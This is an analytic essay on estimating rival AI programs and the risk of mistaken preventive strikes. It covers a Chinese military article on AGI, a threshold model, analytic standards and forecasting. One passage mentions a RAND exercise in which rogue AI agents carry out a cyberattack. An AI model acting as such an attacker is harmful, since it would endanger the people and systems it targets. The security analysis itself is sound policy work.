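Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence tends to go wrong when statesmen do not understand how their counterparts see the world. The United States and China, for example, may see the same company differently. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. A 2025 study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's capabilities and American state power.

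These researchers may have mistaken several actors for one purposeful rival. They may also have been mirror-imaging, since China's own companies work closely with the state. But the connection had some basis, and the US government has since awarded contracts for military AI, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

Americans, for their part, disagree about whether Beijing is racing to AGI at all. Most Western experts think it isn't, according to the translator's introduction to Rong and Hu (2025), *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. The introduction cites this evidence for the majority view:

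- China's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and none for frontier capability.
- Kyle Chan of RAND found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI. Xi Jinping's Politburo study session of April 2025 did not mention it either.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top, though he conceded that he could not see into China's defense sector.

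Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argued in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. He relied heavily on policy documents' use of a Chinese term that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". One translator thinks much of his evidence fits the second meaning better. Chinese companies' ambitions are clearer. DeepSeek's founder has said that "our destination is AGI", but the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones.

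The PLA Daily article is harder to dismiss as a translation problem, because it spells out the Chinese term once and then uses the English letters "AGI". It appeared on 21 January 2025, the day after R1's release. Both authors are at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argue that AGI would do far more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up science itself. They warn that it could make striking first the best defense, and want China to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. They also say that people can easily overestimate what an adversary can do with AGI, because nobody has practical experience of it.

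The article is good evidence that at least two well-placed military thinkers took AGI seriously and that the army's newspaper was willing to print their views, but it does not show that the government had decided to build AGI. The translator found no visible follow-up in later Chinese military writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

The article also reports some Chinese doubts. The authors write that many people think large models merely enhance existing weapons and can't bring about a military revolution. The authors disagree, but even they think that AGI cannot grasp the practical side of war. In a note after the article, an editor adds that whenever people believe they have covered 90 percent of the distance in AI, they may find that they have barely covered 10. This only modestly supports Delaney's view that influential Chinese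 figures doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, because most of these doubts are about what AI can do for an army.

CNAS's judgment that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not a central one seems about right on this evidence. A secret military program could make that judgment wrong, and would leave little public evidence. A Chinese analyst, by contrast, could easily mistake a public proposal, such as an advisory commission's call for an American Manhattan Project, for a government decision.

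### How AI differs from bombs and missiles

In most of the older cases, analysts were judging a government's own weapons. The leading AI developers are private companies, and they publish far more about their work than Stalin's government did about its bomb. But their aims differ, and foreign analysts could easily mistake one founder's ambition for national policy.

AI also has no equivalent of a missile launcher, so an exaggerated belief about a rival's algorithms might last longer than belief in the missile gap did. That belief ended because satellites could rule out suspected launch sites. Released models are the nearest substitute for launch sites, and they helped to correct both errors about DeepSeek within months.

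Finally, nobody has defined the AGI threshold that analysts are trying to forecast. The Soviet test of August 1949 proved that the American estimates had been wrong, though officials still argued about how wrong. With AGI, officials could argue about whether it had happened at all, as the different reactions to GPT-6 Astra suggest. Friedman thinks that officials are overconfident partly because they seldom get explicit feedback on their judgments, and an analyst who forecasts AGI without defining it may never get any.

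## How sure a state would have to be before striking an AI project

Officials who know their estimates may be wrong still have to decide how strong an estimate must be before they act on it. Jacob Stokes of CNAS wanted American agencies to start working on this question. The answer depends on how likely the danger is and on how much the state would lose by striking needlessly or by failing to strike a real threat.

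### The strike threshold

A simple model of the decision needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the rival's project is dangerous and near success.
- s is the chance that a strike would stop such a project.
- L is the loss the state would suffer if the project succeeded.
- K is the cost of striking, including any retaliation.

A strike prevents the loss only if the project is dangerous and the attack works, so its expected benefit is p·s·L. The state pays K in every case. It therefore gains by striking if

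p·s·L > K, which is the same as p > K / (s·L).

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. Suppose the loss would be 20 times as bad for the state as striking (K = 1, L = 20) and a strike has an even chance of working (s = 0.5). The threshold is then 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10 percent. A state with these beliefs should attack even a project it thinks is very probably harmless.

The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions change. All the numbers here are invented.

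| Situation | K | s | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10% |
| The loss seems five times as bad | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% |
| The state could live with the rival's success | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% |
| The rival has dispersed its chips | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 50% |
| The rival would retaliate heavily | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 100%, so never |
| A deniable cyberattack, cheap but unreliable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 5% |

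The cyberattack in the last row works only a fifth as often as the strike in the first, but its threshold is half as high because its downsides are so small. A state would therefore launch a cyberattack on weaker evidence than it would need for a missile strike, and would hit harmless projects more often.

### What one indicator is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of a rival's large AI projects are dangerous and near success. Analysts have an indicator, perhaps a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research, that appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, they would see this:

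| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator present | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Indicator absent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 projects with the indicator are dangerous, or about 14 percent, because harmless projects are so common that they produce most of the alarms. An official who heard that the indicator catches 80 percent of dangerous projects could easily think that 80 percent of the projects with the indicator are dangerous.

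Since 14 percent is above the 10 percent threshold, the state strikes all 114 projects. It is wrong about six times in seven, because 98 of them are no threat to it. In the model, the strikes are still worthwhile, because the state loses 114 units by carrying them out and avoids losing 160 by stopping half of the 16 dangerous projects.

A second indicator of the same quality raises the probability that a project is dangerous from 14 to about 57 percent if it is independent, meaning that harmless projects that show the first indicator are no more likely than other harmless projects to show the second. Of the projects that show the first, about 13 of the 16 dangerous ones and 10 of the 98 harmless ones would also show the second. If the second report merely copies the first, the probability stays at 14 percent, however many agencies repeat it.

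Real indicators would often be partly correlated. A company that builds an ordinary data center buys chips and uses more power, so the two signs tend to appear together. If half of the harmless projects that showed the first sign also showed the second, seeing both would raise the probability that a project is dangerous only to about 21 percent.

### The value of waiting

The state could instead wait to strike until the second indicator also appears. It would then strike only about 23 of the 114 projects. Those strikes would cause losses of about 23 and prevent losses of 128, for a net gain of about 105, compared with 46 for striking on the first indicator. The state would attack about 10 harmless projects instead of 98, but would miss about three dangerous ones.

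While the state waits, a dangerous project might succeed, or its owner might move it out of reach. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless one of these happens to about half of the dangerous projects before the second indicator comes in.

The risk of waiting too long to strike depends on how long a capability jump takes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that most projections allow months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. They were answering David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, who thought the jump might take days to weeks. If a jump takes two years and the state has no idea how far along the jump is, there is about a 4 percent chance that waiting a month will make a strike too late. For a three-month jump the chance is one in three, which is still low enough to make waiting worthwhile. If a jump takes two weeks,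 a strike after a month is certain to be too late.

However, a very frightened government gains nothing by waiting. Suppose it thinks the loss would be 100 times the harm from a strike, so that its threshold is 2 percent. If the second indicator fails to appear, the probability drops from 14 to 3.5 percent, which is still above the threshold. The government would strike whatever it learned, so better intelligence would not restrain it, though expecting a smaller loss might.

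Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. A state that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough in decent shape could reasonably demand much better evidence before attacking, as in the third row of the first table.

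### What the model leaves out

The biggest weakness is the 2 percent base rate, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no record of how often projects come close. If the base rate were 0.5 percent, the same indicator would give a probability of about 4 percent, and the state should hold off. At a base rate of 10 percent, it would give 47 percent. Two analysts who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether to strike because they assume different base rates.

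In the model, a state also loses no more by hitting a harmless project than by hitting a dangerous one. It would probably lose more, because other states would learn that restraint won't protect them. If the loss from a mistaken strike were 2 instead of 1, the threshold in the starting case would rise from 10 to about 18 percent, and the first indicator alone would no longer justify an attack. A strike might also delay a project without stopping it, and the state would then gain only the value of the delay.

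Finally, this model leaves out the possibility that the rival attacks first. If the state thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will start the same conflict anyway, striking first adds only 0.6 to its expected costs, and the threshold falls from 10 to 6 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's lower threshold gives the other a reason to lower its own, which is the spiral Arnold described.

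*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two economies would grow most if both countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage without needing to estimate how close the rival is to AGI. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because they often make cooperation easier by letting players punish a cheat later. Cooperation becomes possible once the game includes dangers to both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs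 Root assigned and may not apply to a government that sees less to gain from sabotage.

### The hair-trigger warning and the reply

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, think MAIM would make mistaken strikes more likely. States would find it so hard to know when a rival's project had become dangerous that they would watch each other almost obsessively, and they could easily misread what they saw. The three fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

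Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the model's terms, p is uncertain, s is low and K is enormous. Those values suggest that there would be no strikes at all. The fear that states would strike too readily could still be justified if leaders who would dismiss the idea in calm times might be tempted in a crisis. Mazarr allows for this, saying that a state might act rashly if it expected a rival to gain an advantage suddenly.

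He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others, and its benefits to take years to appear because people must still test discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, no single moment would give a rival total dominance, and L would be much smaller than MAIM's supporters assume. He reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to fear such a moment. American officials think they are ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

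Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward mistaken attacks with or without a doctrine of deterrence. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models. In their view, MAIM's talks and verification would reduce these risks, and states could begin with mild sabotage to show they were prepared to do worse.

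Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the incentive to attack does not depend on anyone having adopted MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage could still make attacks more likely, since agencies would prepare for them and leaders might feel bound to carry out their threats. Hendrycks and Khoja compare AI sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts show that a state will sometimes attack another's research program, but they are weaker evidence about the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

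The two sides would also read the same evidence differently. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that nobody could gain from attacking it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardened its projects while dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. A government that followed Mazarr's advice for purely defensive reasons could therefore look belligerent to one that accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning.

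Hardening is weak evidence that a project is dangerous if harmless projects need protection too. Suppose that, under threat of sabotage, 90 percent of dangerous projects and 60 percent of harmless ones are hardened. A state that thought a project had a 14 percent chance of being dangerous should raise that only to about 20 percent after seeing it hardened. A refusal to negotiate would be some further evidence of danger, though a state might also refuse because it had just been hacked.

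### How likely a preventive war is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war was low, but that a state was more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

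The second finding is surprising, because most writing on MAIM is about the state that is behind. One possible reason, in the threshold model, is that a state that already had AGI might expect its attacks to work better and fear retaliation less, so s would be higher and K lower. It could still misjudge its target and attack a follower that was far from catching up.

A low probability of war does not rule out frequent sabotage, since Delaney thought hacking much more likely than missile strikes.

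Uncertainty might also hold leaders back. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reposted under a Spanish title, suggests that doubts about AGI could either strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks while the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. The threshold model leaves out this second effect because it treats a vague guess of 14 percent the same as a well-founded estimate of 14 percent. Real leaders may treat them differently, and many would find it hard to order an attack on a nuclear power because analysts saw a one-in-seven chance that a data center was dangerous.

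Leaders' beliefs could matter more than the technical facts. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, because that state could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. The editors pair this with Karl Mueller's point that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A leader might attack because he wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralize his nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

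The newsletter Import AI, discussing a retitled version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, asks whether people who advise governments should explain to policymakers how powerful AI could become or say little and hope things stay calm. Explaining could raise policymakers' estimate of L and so lower the threshold for attack. But saying little seems worse, because policymakers would then first hear about superintelligence during a crisis, perhaps from people who wanted them to strike.

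### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity. Before AGI arrives, states won't know what their rivals can do or what they would tolerate, and the longer this lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would end the ambiguity sooner. AGI might then help states by simulating how each side would react to the other's moves.

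Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and set up military contacts, but the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

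They also disagree about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects suspicion to last for decades has more reason to want to shorten that period.

Some arithmetic shows what each would have to establish. If the chance of a mistaken strike is 2 percent a year for 20 years, the total risk is about 33 percent. If a faster race lasts three years at 10 percent a year, the total is about 27 percent, and Kreps is right. At 15 percent a year it is about 39 percent, and Brundage is right. (These rates are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones.)

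Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the scale of training, even if the models' designs stay secret. Without that openness, a rival in a fast race would have fewer observations and less time to interpret them. The editors ask whether competition makes such openness less likely. It probably would under MAIM, which rewards concealment. Kreps's case for speed is therefore weakest where states are already threatening to strike.

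### What players do in exercises

No government has had to make this decision, so some of the evidence comes from games. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and technology companies in a race to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

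In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants advise the American government in a crisis. Each scenario combines an immediate threat to national or economic security with a sign that more powerful AI is on the way. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants work out what the events mean before recommending a response. Predd and colleagues heard aggressive advice from participants who believed in a first-mover advantage. This fits the threshold model, because those participants were in effect assuming a large L and little time to wait.

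Predd and colleagues later reported on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which a simulated committee of senior officials had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This scenario is closer to the incidents of 2026 than to a decision about a rival's data center, because the attackers were not acting for a state. Girven also mentions a scenario called Cyber Surprise in an account of the series.

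These exercises can't show how often a real government would strike. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they give players a strong bias toward action. Players may find it dull to wait for better intelligence, and they face no real retaliation if they bomb the wrong building.

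## Making estimates of rival AI programs more reliable

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004. It required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, to make sure that finished intelligence was objective, timely and well argued. ODNI issued its rules in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The director revised them in January 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to the official web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

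### What Directive 203 requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets nine standards for written analysis. Several of them address mistakes that the agencies made over Iraq:

- Analysts should describe how good their sources are, including a source's access, motives and possible bias. Curveball's reports had gone out without any such check.
- They should separate what the intelligence contains from what they assume, and explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong.
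- They should assess plausible alternatives, especially where an unlikely event would matter a great deal. The possibility that Saddam had disarmed never got this treatment.
- They should tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

The rule on disagreements might not have fixed the problem with the aluminum tubes. It covers differences in judgment, but the CIA and the Energy Department had reached the same judgment for incompatible reasons.

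### Probability and confidence

The directive also fixes the meaning of the words analysts use for probability.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
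| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is distinct from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a probability are. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Because readers confused the two, the directive forbids analysts to give a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

This has not worked as well as ODNI hoped. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in 2019 and released in 2024, found that the agencies agreed on three levels of confidence (high, moderate and low) but not on how to choose between them. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether the rival might be deceiving them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also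 pointed out that the two scales are not fully independent. It makes little sense to call an invasion almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

The probability terms are also too coarse for deciding whether to strike an AI project. In the starting case of the earlier model, the strike threshold was 10 percent, which falls inside "very unlikely". A president who read that a dangerous breakthrough was very unlikely could not tell whether the probability was 6 percent, below the threshold, or 18 percent, well above it. Analysts would have to give a number. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recommends finer scales for forecasts in general.

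### Trials of competing hypotheses

The 2004 law also pushed analysts toward structured methods, which are set procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, from −2 to +2. The analyst discards evidence that fits every explanation equally well, adds up only the negative ratings, and favors the explanation with the fewest points against it.

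Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can produce odd results because it ignores positive ratings. Suppose four reports strongly support the view that a data center is for commercial use and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. The same reports are barely relevant to the view that it is a secret military project, but one mildly contradicts it, for a score of −1. Under ACH, the secret project is the more likely explanation.

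The American government's 2009 training manual called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) highly effective but cited no evidence. Fifty British analysts later took part in a trial of it. They had to work out which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, given each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Half, chosen at random, had just learned ACH and had to use it. The others could work however they liked.

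| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of a clue's usefulness and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have been off by 33 points on average. The difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that ACH helps. The method did make analysts much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but this didn't improve their probability estimates. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the same analysts had used the information, and found that those using ACH were less likely to take account of the base rates, which were the tribes' sizes. That would be a serious fault in judging AI projects, where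 estimates depend heavily on the base rate.

Other trials have not supported the method either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared it with a procedure based on Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities, and found that neither improved accuracy. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), the participants apparently failed to apply ACH properly. A made-up puzzle about tribes also differs from real intelligence work, where the hardest part may be thinking of the right explanation. A grid might help with that, but these experiments hardly tested it.

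Two simple calculations helped more. Adjusting each British analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all fifty analysts cut it to 9, and averaging just two or three people's figures gave most of that benefit. Part of the gain from averaging is mechanical, since pulling numbers toward the middle improves even random guesses. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately by likelihood, which averaging random guesses did not.

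Short training can also help. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) reports that brief instruction made 43 analysts' probability judgments more coherent. Mandel, a Canadian defense researcher, worked on most of these trials, so it would be good for other groups to repeat them.

### Devil's advocates, red teams and Team B

Another way to test a judgment is to have a devil's advocate argue against it, whatever he or she privately thinks. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, recommends that policymakers have a permanent devil's advocate to make them plan for unlikely events. It points out that American and Israeli intelligence have had contrarian units for decades. The Hamas attack in October 2023 still surprised Israel,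 though one failure doesn't show that such units are useless.

A devil's advocate objects every time, so the objection itself is not evidence that the prevailing view is wrong, and busy officials may learn to ignore it. The advocate's arguments can still be valuable if they include facts that others have missed, such as the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket.

Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest having a red team of scientists and engineers play the rival, by giving them the constraints a competitor faces and asking what they would build. A red team limited to the chips DeepSeek could buy might have tried writing software tailored to that hardware, as DeepSeek did. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that the exercise fails when the players know too little about the rival and make the choices they would make in their own work.

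A competing team of analysts can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let panels of outside experts, which became known as Team B, assess Soviet strategic forces using the same secret evidence as the intelligence agencies' analysts. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, consisted mostly of people who already believed the agencies were underrating the threat.

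The review was a reasonable idea, because the estimates of the 1960s had underestimated the growth in Soviet missiles. But the panel made large errors of its own. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviets had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that they might have deployed one. The CIA later reasoned in much the same way about suspected mobile weapons plants in Iraq.

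Every outside panel pushed for higher estimates, and nobody set up another team to argue that the estimates were too high. The exercise could correct an underestimate but was likely to turn an accurate estimate into an overestimate. An agency that wants a second opinion on Chinese AI should therefore choose reviewers without knowing what they will conclude, or appoint a team on each side.

### Forecasting tournaments and the record on AI

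In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of possible near-term events, and the organizers score their forecasts, usually with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

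*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Forecasters who had less than an hour of training did 6 to 11 percent better than those who had none. That would lower an error score of 0.20 to 0.18 or 0.19, a modest gain for so little training. Practice and general cognitive ability also helped.

Training has to correct the error people actually make, however. The officials Friedman surveyed were overconfident, while the Canadian analysts he cited were underconfident. Warning everyone against overconfidence might help the officials, but it could make the analysts hedge even more. An agency that compares its forecasts with outcomes can find out whether its own people are overconfident or underconfident and adjust their forecasts accordingly.

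Forecasters have done worse on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported that its median expert had forecast a score of 14 percent on a coding benchmark for 2026. A model then scored 33 percent. Doubling every forecast from now on would be a mistake, because a single benchmark is weak evidence and a change of test settings can move a score a lot, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Still, an intelligence agency that consulted outside experts about Chinese AI could underestimate it in the same way.

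It is also unclear how far the success of the tournaments carries over to predicting a capability jump. The tournament questions had definite answers and deadlines, and "Is China close to AGI?" has neither. Analysts could instead ask whether a Chinese model will reach a given score on a private test by June, and learn from the answer.

### Proposals for better intelligence on AI

Most proposals for better AI intelligence came after DeepSeek released R1. Tim Fist, for example, proposed a team to test foreign models. An article in The Cipher Brief proposed expanding ODNI's small Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology into a "Techno-Economic Intelligence Center" that would analyze foreign technology using every kind of source, plan what to collect, and deal with companies on the agencies' behalf. The article also called for looser rules on contact with industry, and for more security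 clearances at the Commerce Department so that export control officials could help decide what intelligence to collect.

Its other main proposal was for yearly net assessments of important technologies, to be briefed to Congress and the public. A net assessment normally compares both sides. In 1961, the Soviets' four missile launchers were hard to interpret without knowing that the Americans had dozens, and a count of Chinese chips is similarly hard to interpret on its own. For AI, the agencies would need information about American companies' unreleased models, which the companies may not want to share.

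Langan Riekhof and Lin agree that contact matters. They say that R1 did not surprise most AI researchers, and they blame officials' surprise on how seldom officials talked to them. This is probably too generous to the researchers, since many leading American developers said that they were surprised as well. The two authors also recommend constant monitoring of papers, patents and commercial activity, and reviews that ask why policymakers ignored a warning as well as why analysts failed to give one. (They overstate one old error themselves, putting the American misjudgment of the Soviet bomb at five years or more instead of about four.)

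With closer contact, analysts would have to treat a company's briefing as they treat any other source and record its motives alongside its claims.

By late 2026 CAISI was doing the testing that Fist wanted, and much faster than it had for R1, though this testing can help only with models that outsiders can use. It is less clear how far the government has adopted the other ideas, because agencies don't have to announce new contact rules or classified assessments.

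### The 2026 threat assessment

The agencies' public position on Chinese AI is brief. In the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. It credited China with a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and growing foreign partnerships, and said China was driving AI adoption at scale. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI was more prominent in this assessment than in the previous two, although the 2025 edition had already mentioned the 2030 goal.

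The AI section says that the United States leads but not by how much. It gives no probability that China will reach its goal and no confidence level for any judgment, and it does not discuss AGI or automated research. The same document is more specific elsewhere, projecting, for instance, that the number of foreign missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Neither Congress nor Beijing could learn from the public text how close American analysts think China is to a capability jump. The survey is short, though, and the agencies offer policymakers more in classified form.

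### A worked estimate

An estimate that followed the directive could be short. In this invented example, a government wants to know whether a foreign company will fully automate its AI research within six months. The analysts define full automation as a month of normal research with no human researchers involved, so they can later check whether their estimate was right.

The company's customers complain of slower service although its data centers look as busy as ever, which suggests that it has moved chips from serving customers to research. It has also stopped publishing its models. The analysts treat these two changes as one piece of evidence, because a company that needed its chips and staff for a big project might well make both. They consider three explanations.

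| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of seeing both signs if true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to automating its research | 5% | 60% | 11% |
| Training an ordinary, larger model | 60% | 30% | 64% |
| Short of chips or changing its business | 35% | 20% | 25% |

The last column comes from multiplying the two before it, which gives 3, 18 and 7, and dividing each result by their total of 28.

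The analysts write that the company is very unlikely (about 11 percent) to automate its research within six months. In a separate sentence, they say their confidence is low because they have no source inside the company, the complaints come from anonymous customers, and the answer depends heavily on the first column. One agency thinks 2 percent is a better starting point because no company has yet automated its research, and arrives at about 4 percent. Another starts at 10 percent because AI already does much of the company's programming, and arrives at about 20 percent. The first page of the estimate includes all three figures and the reasons for them.

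It also lists what would change the judgment. A tested source inside the company might report that AI systems now choose and run most of the experiments. If such a report were 12 times as likely to come from a company close to automation as from any other, the main figure would rise from 11 to about 59 percent. If the company instead released an ordinary new model next month, and a company close to automation were half as likely as others to do that, the figure would fall from 11 to about 6 percent.

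## Checks between an estimate and a strike

A government can follow all the rules of good analysis and still wrongly conclude that a rival is close to a capability jump. It may still avoid attacking a harmless project if its procedures require it to test the estimate before anyone acts. These procedures take time, and each protects against different mistakes.

### Independent confirmation and outside review

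A government could require at least two kinds of evidence before a strike, as the Americans did with satellites and radars. This protects it from a single bad source such as Curveball, provided that the two kinds of evidence can be wrong independently of each other. For example, a spy might report that AI systems now run most of a company's experiments, and the company's newest model might do unusually well on a private test. Both signs could be misleading, but probably for different reasons.

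The rule misses dangerous projects that show only one sign, but a third kind of evidence can reduce these misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each kind appears in 80 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, and that the three are independent.

| Rule for striking | Dangerous projects hit | Harmless projects hit |
|---|---|---|
| One sign is enough | 80% | 10% |
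| Both of two signs | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three signs | About 90% | About 3% |

Requiring any two of three signs gives better results in both columns than relying on one. The gain would be smaller in practice because real signs overlap, and the third kind of evidence may take years to arrange.

More evidence does not help if analysts reason badly from it. A reviewer outside the agency might notice the bad reasoning, especially one who reads the original reports and gives a probability before learning the agency's. But a review takes time and exposes secrets to more people, and a reviewer with strong views can make the estimate worse, as Team B did.

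A review also achieves nothing if leaders don't wait for it before they decide. By March 2003 the IAEA's inspectors had undercut the American claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, but the invasion went ahead.

### Asking the rival and starting with reversible steps

Asking the rival is most useful when there is a harmless explanation that outsiders would not guess. A bare denial is weak evidence, so it's better to ask for something an innocent rival could supply more easily than a guilty one, such as records of the customers a data center is serving. In the Hugging Face case, comparing information about stolen credentials revealed the truth, but a general question to OpenAI might not have.

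Asking the rival reveals what the government is watching, and a guilty rival may lie or move its chips. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured President Kennedy that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy knew this was false because he already had photographs of the missile sites. A government that asks should decide beforehand how long to wait and keep collecting evidence while it waits.

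Before deciding whether to strike, a state can take steps that it could later undo, such as warning the rival privately or restricting sales of chips. This limits the harm from an overestimate, whatever caused it. But mild measures may be too weak, and they may lead the rival to expect harsher ones. Some attacks are also less reversible than they look. A hacker who only means to pause a training run might damage the model, and the victim could not be sure that the hacker had left nothing behind.

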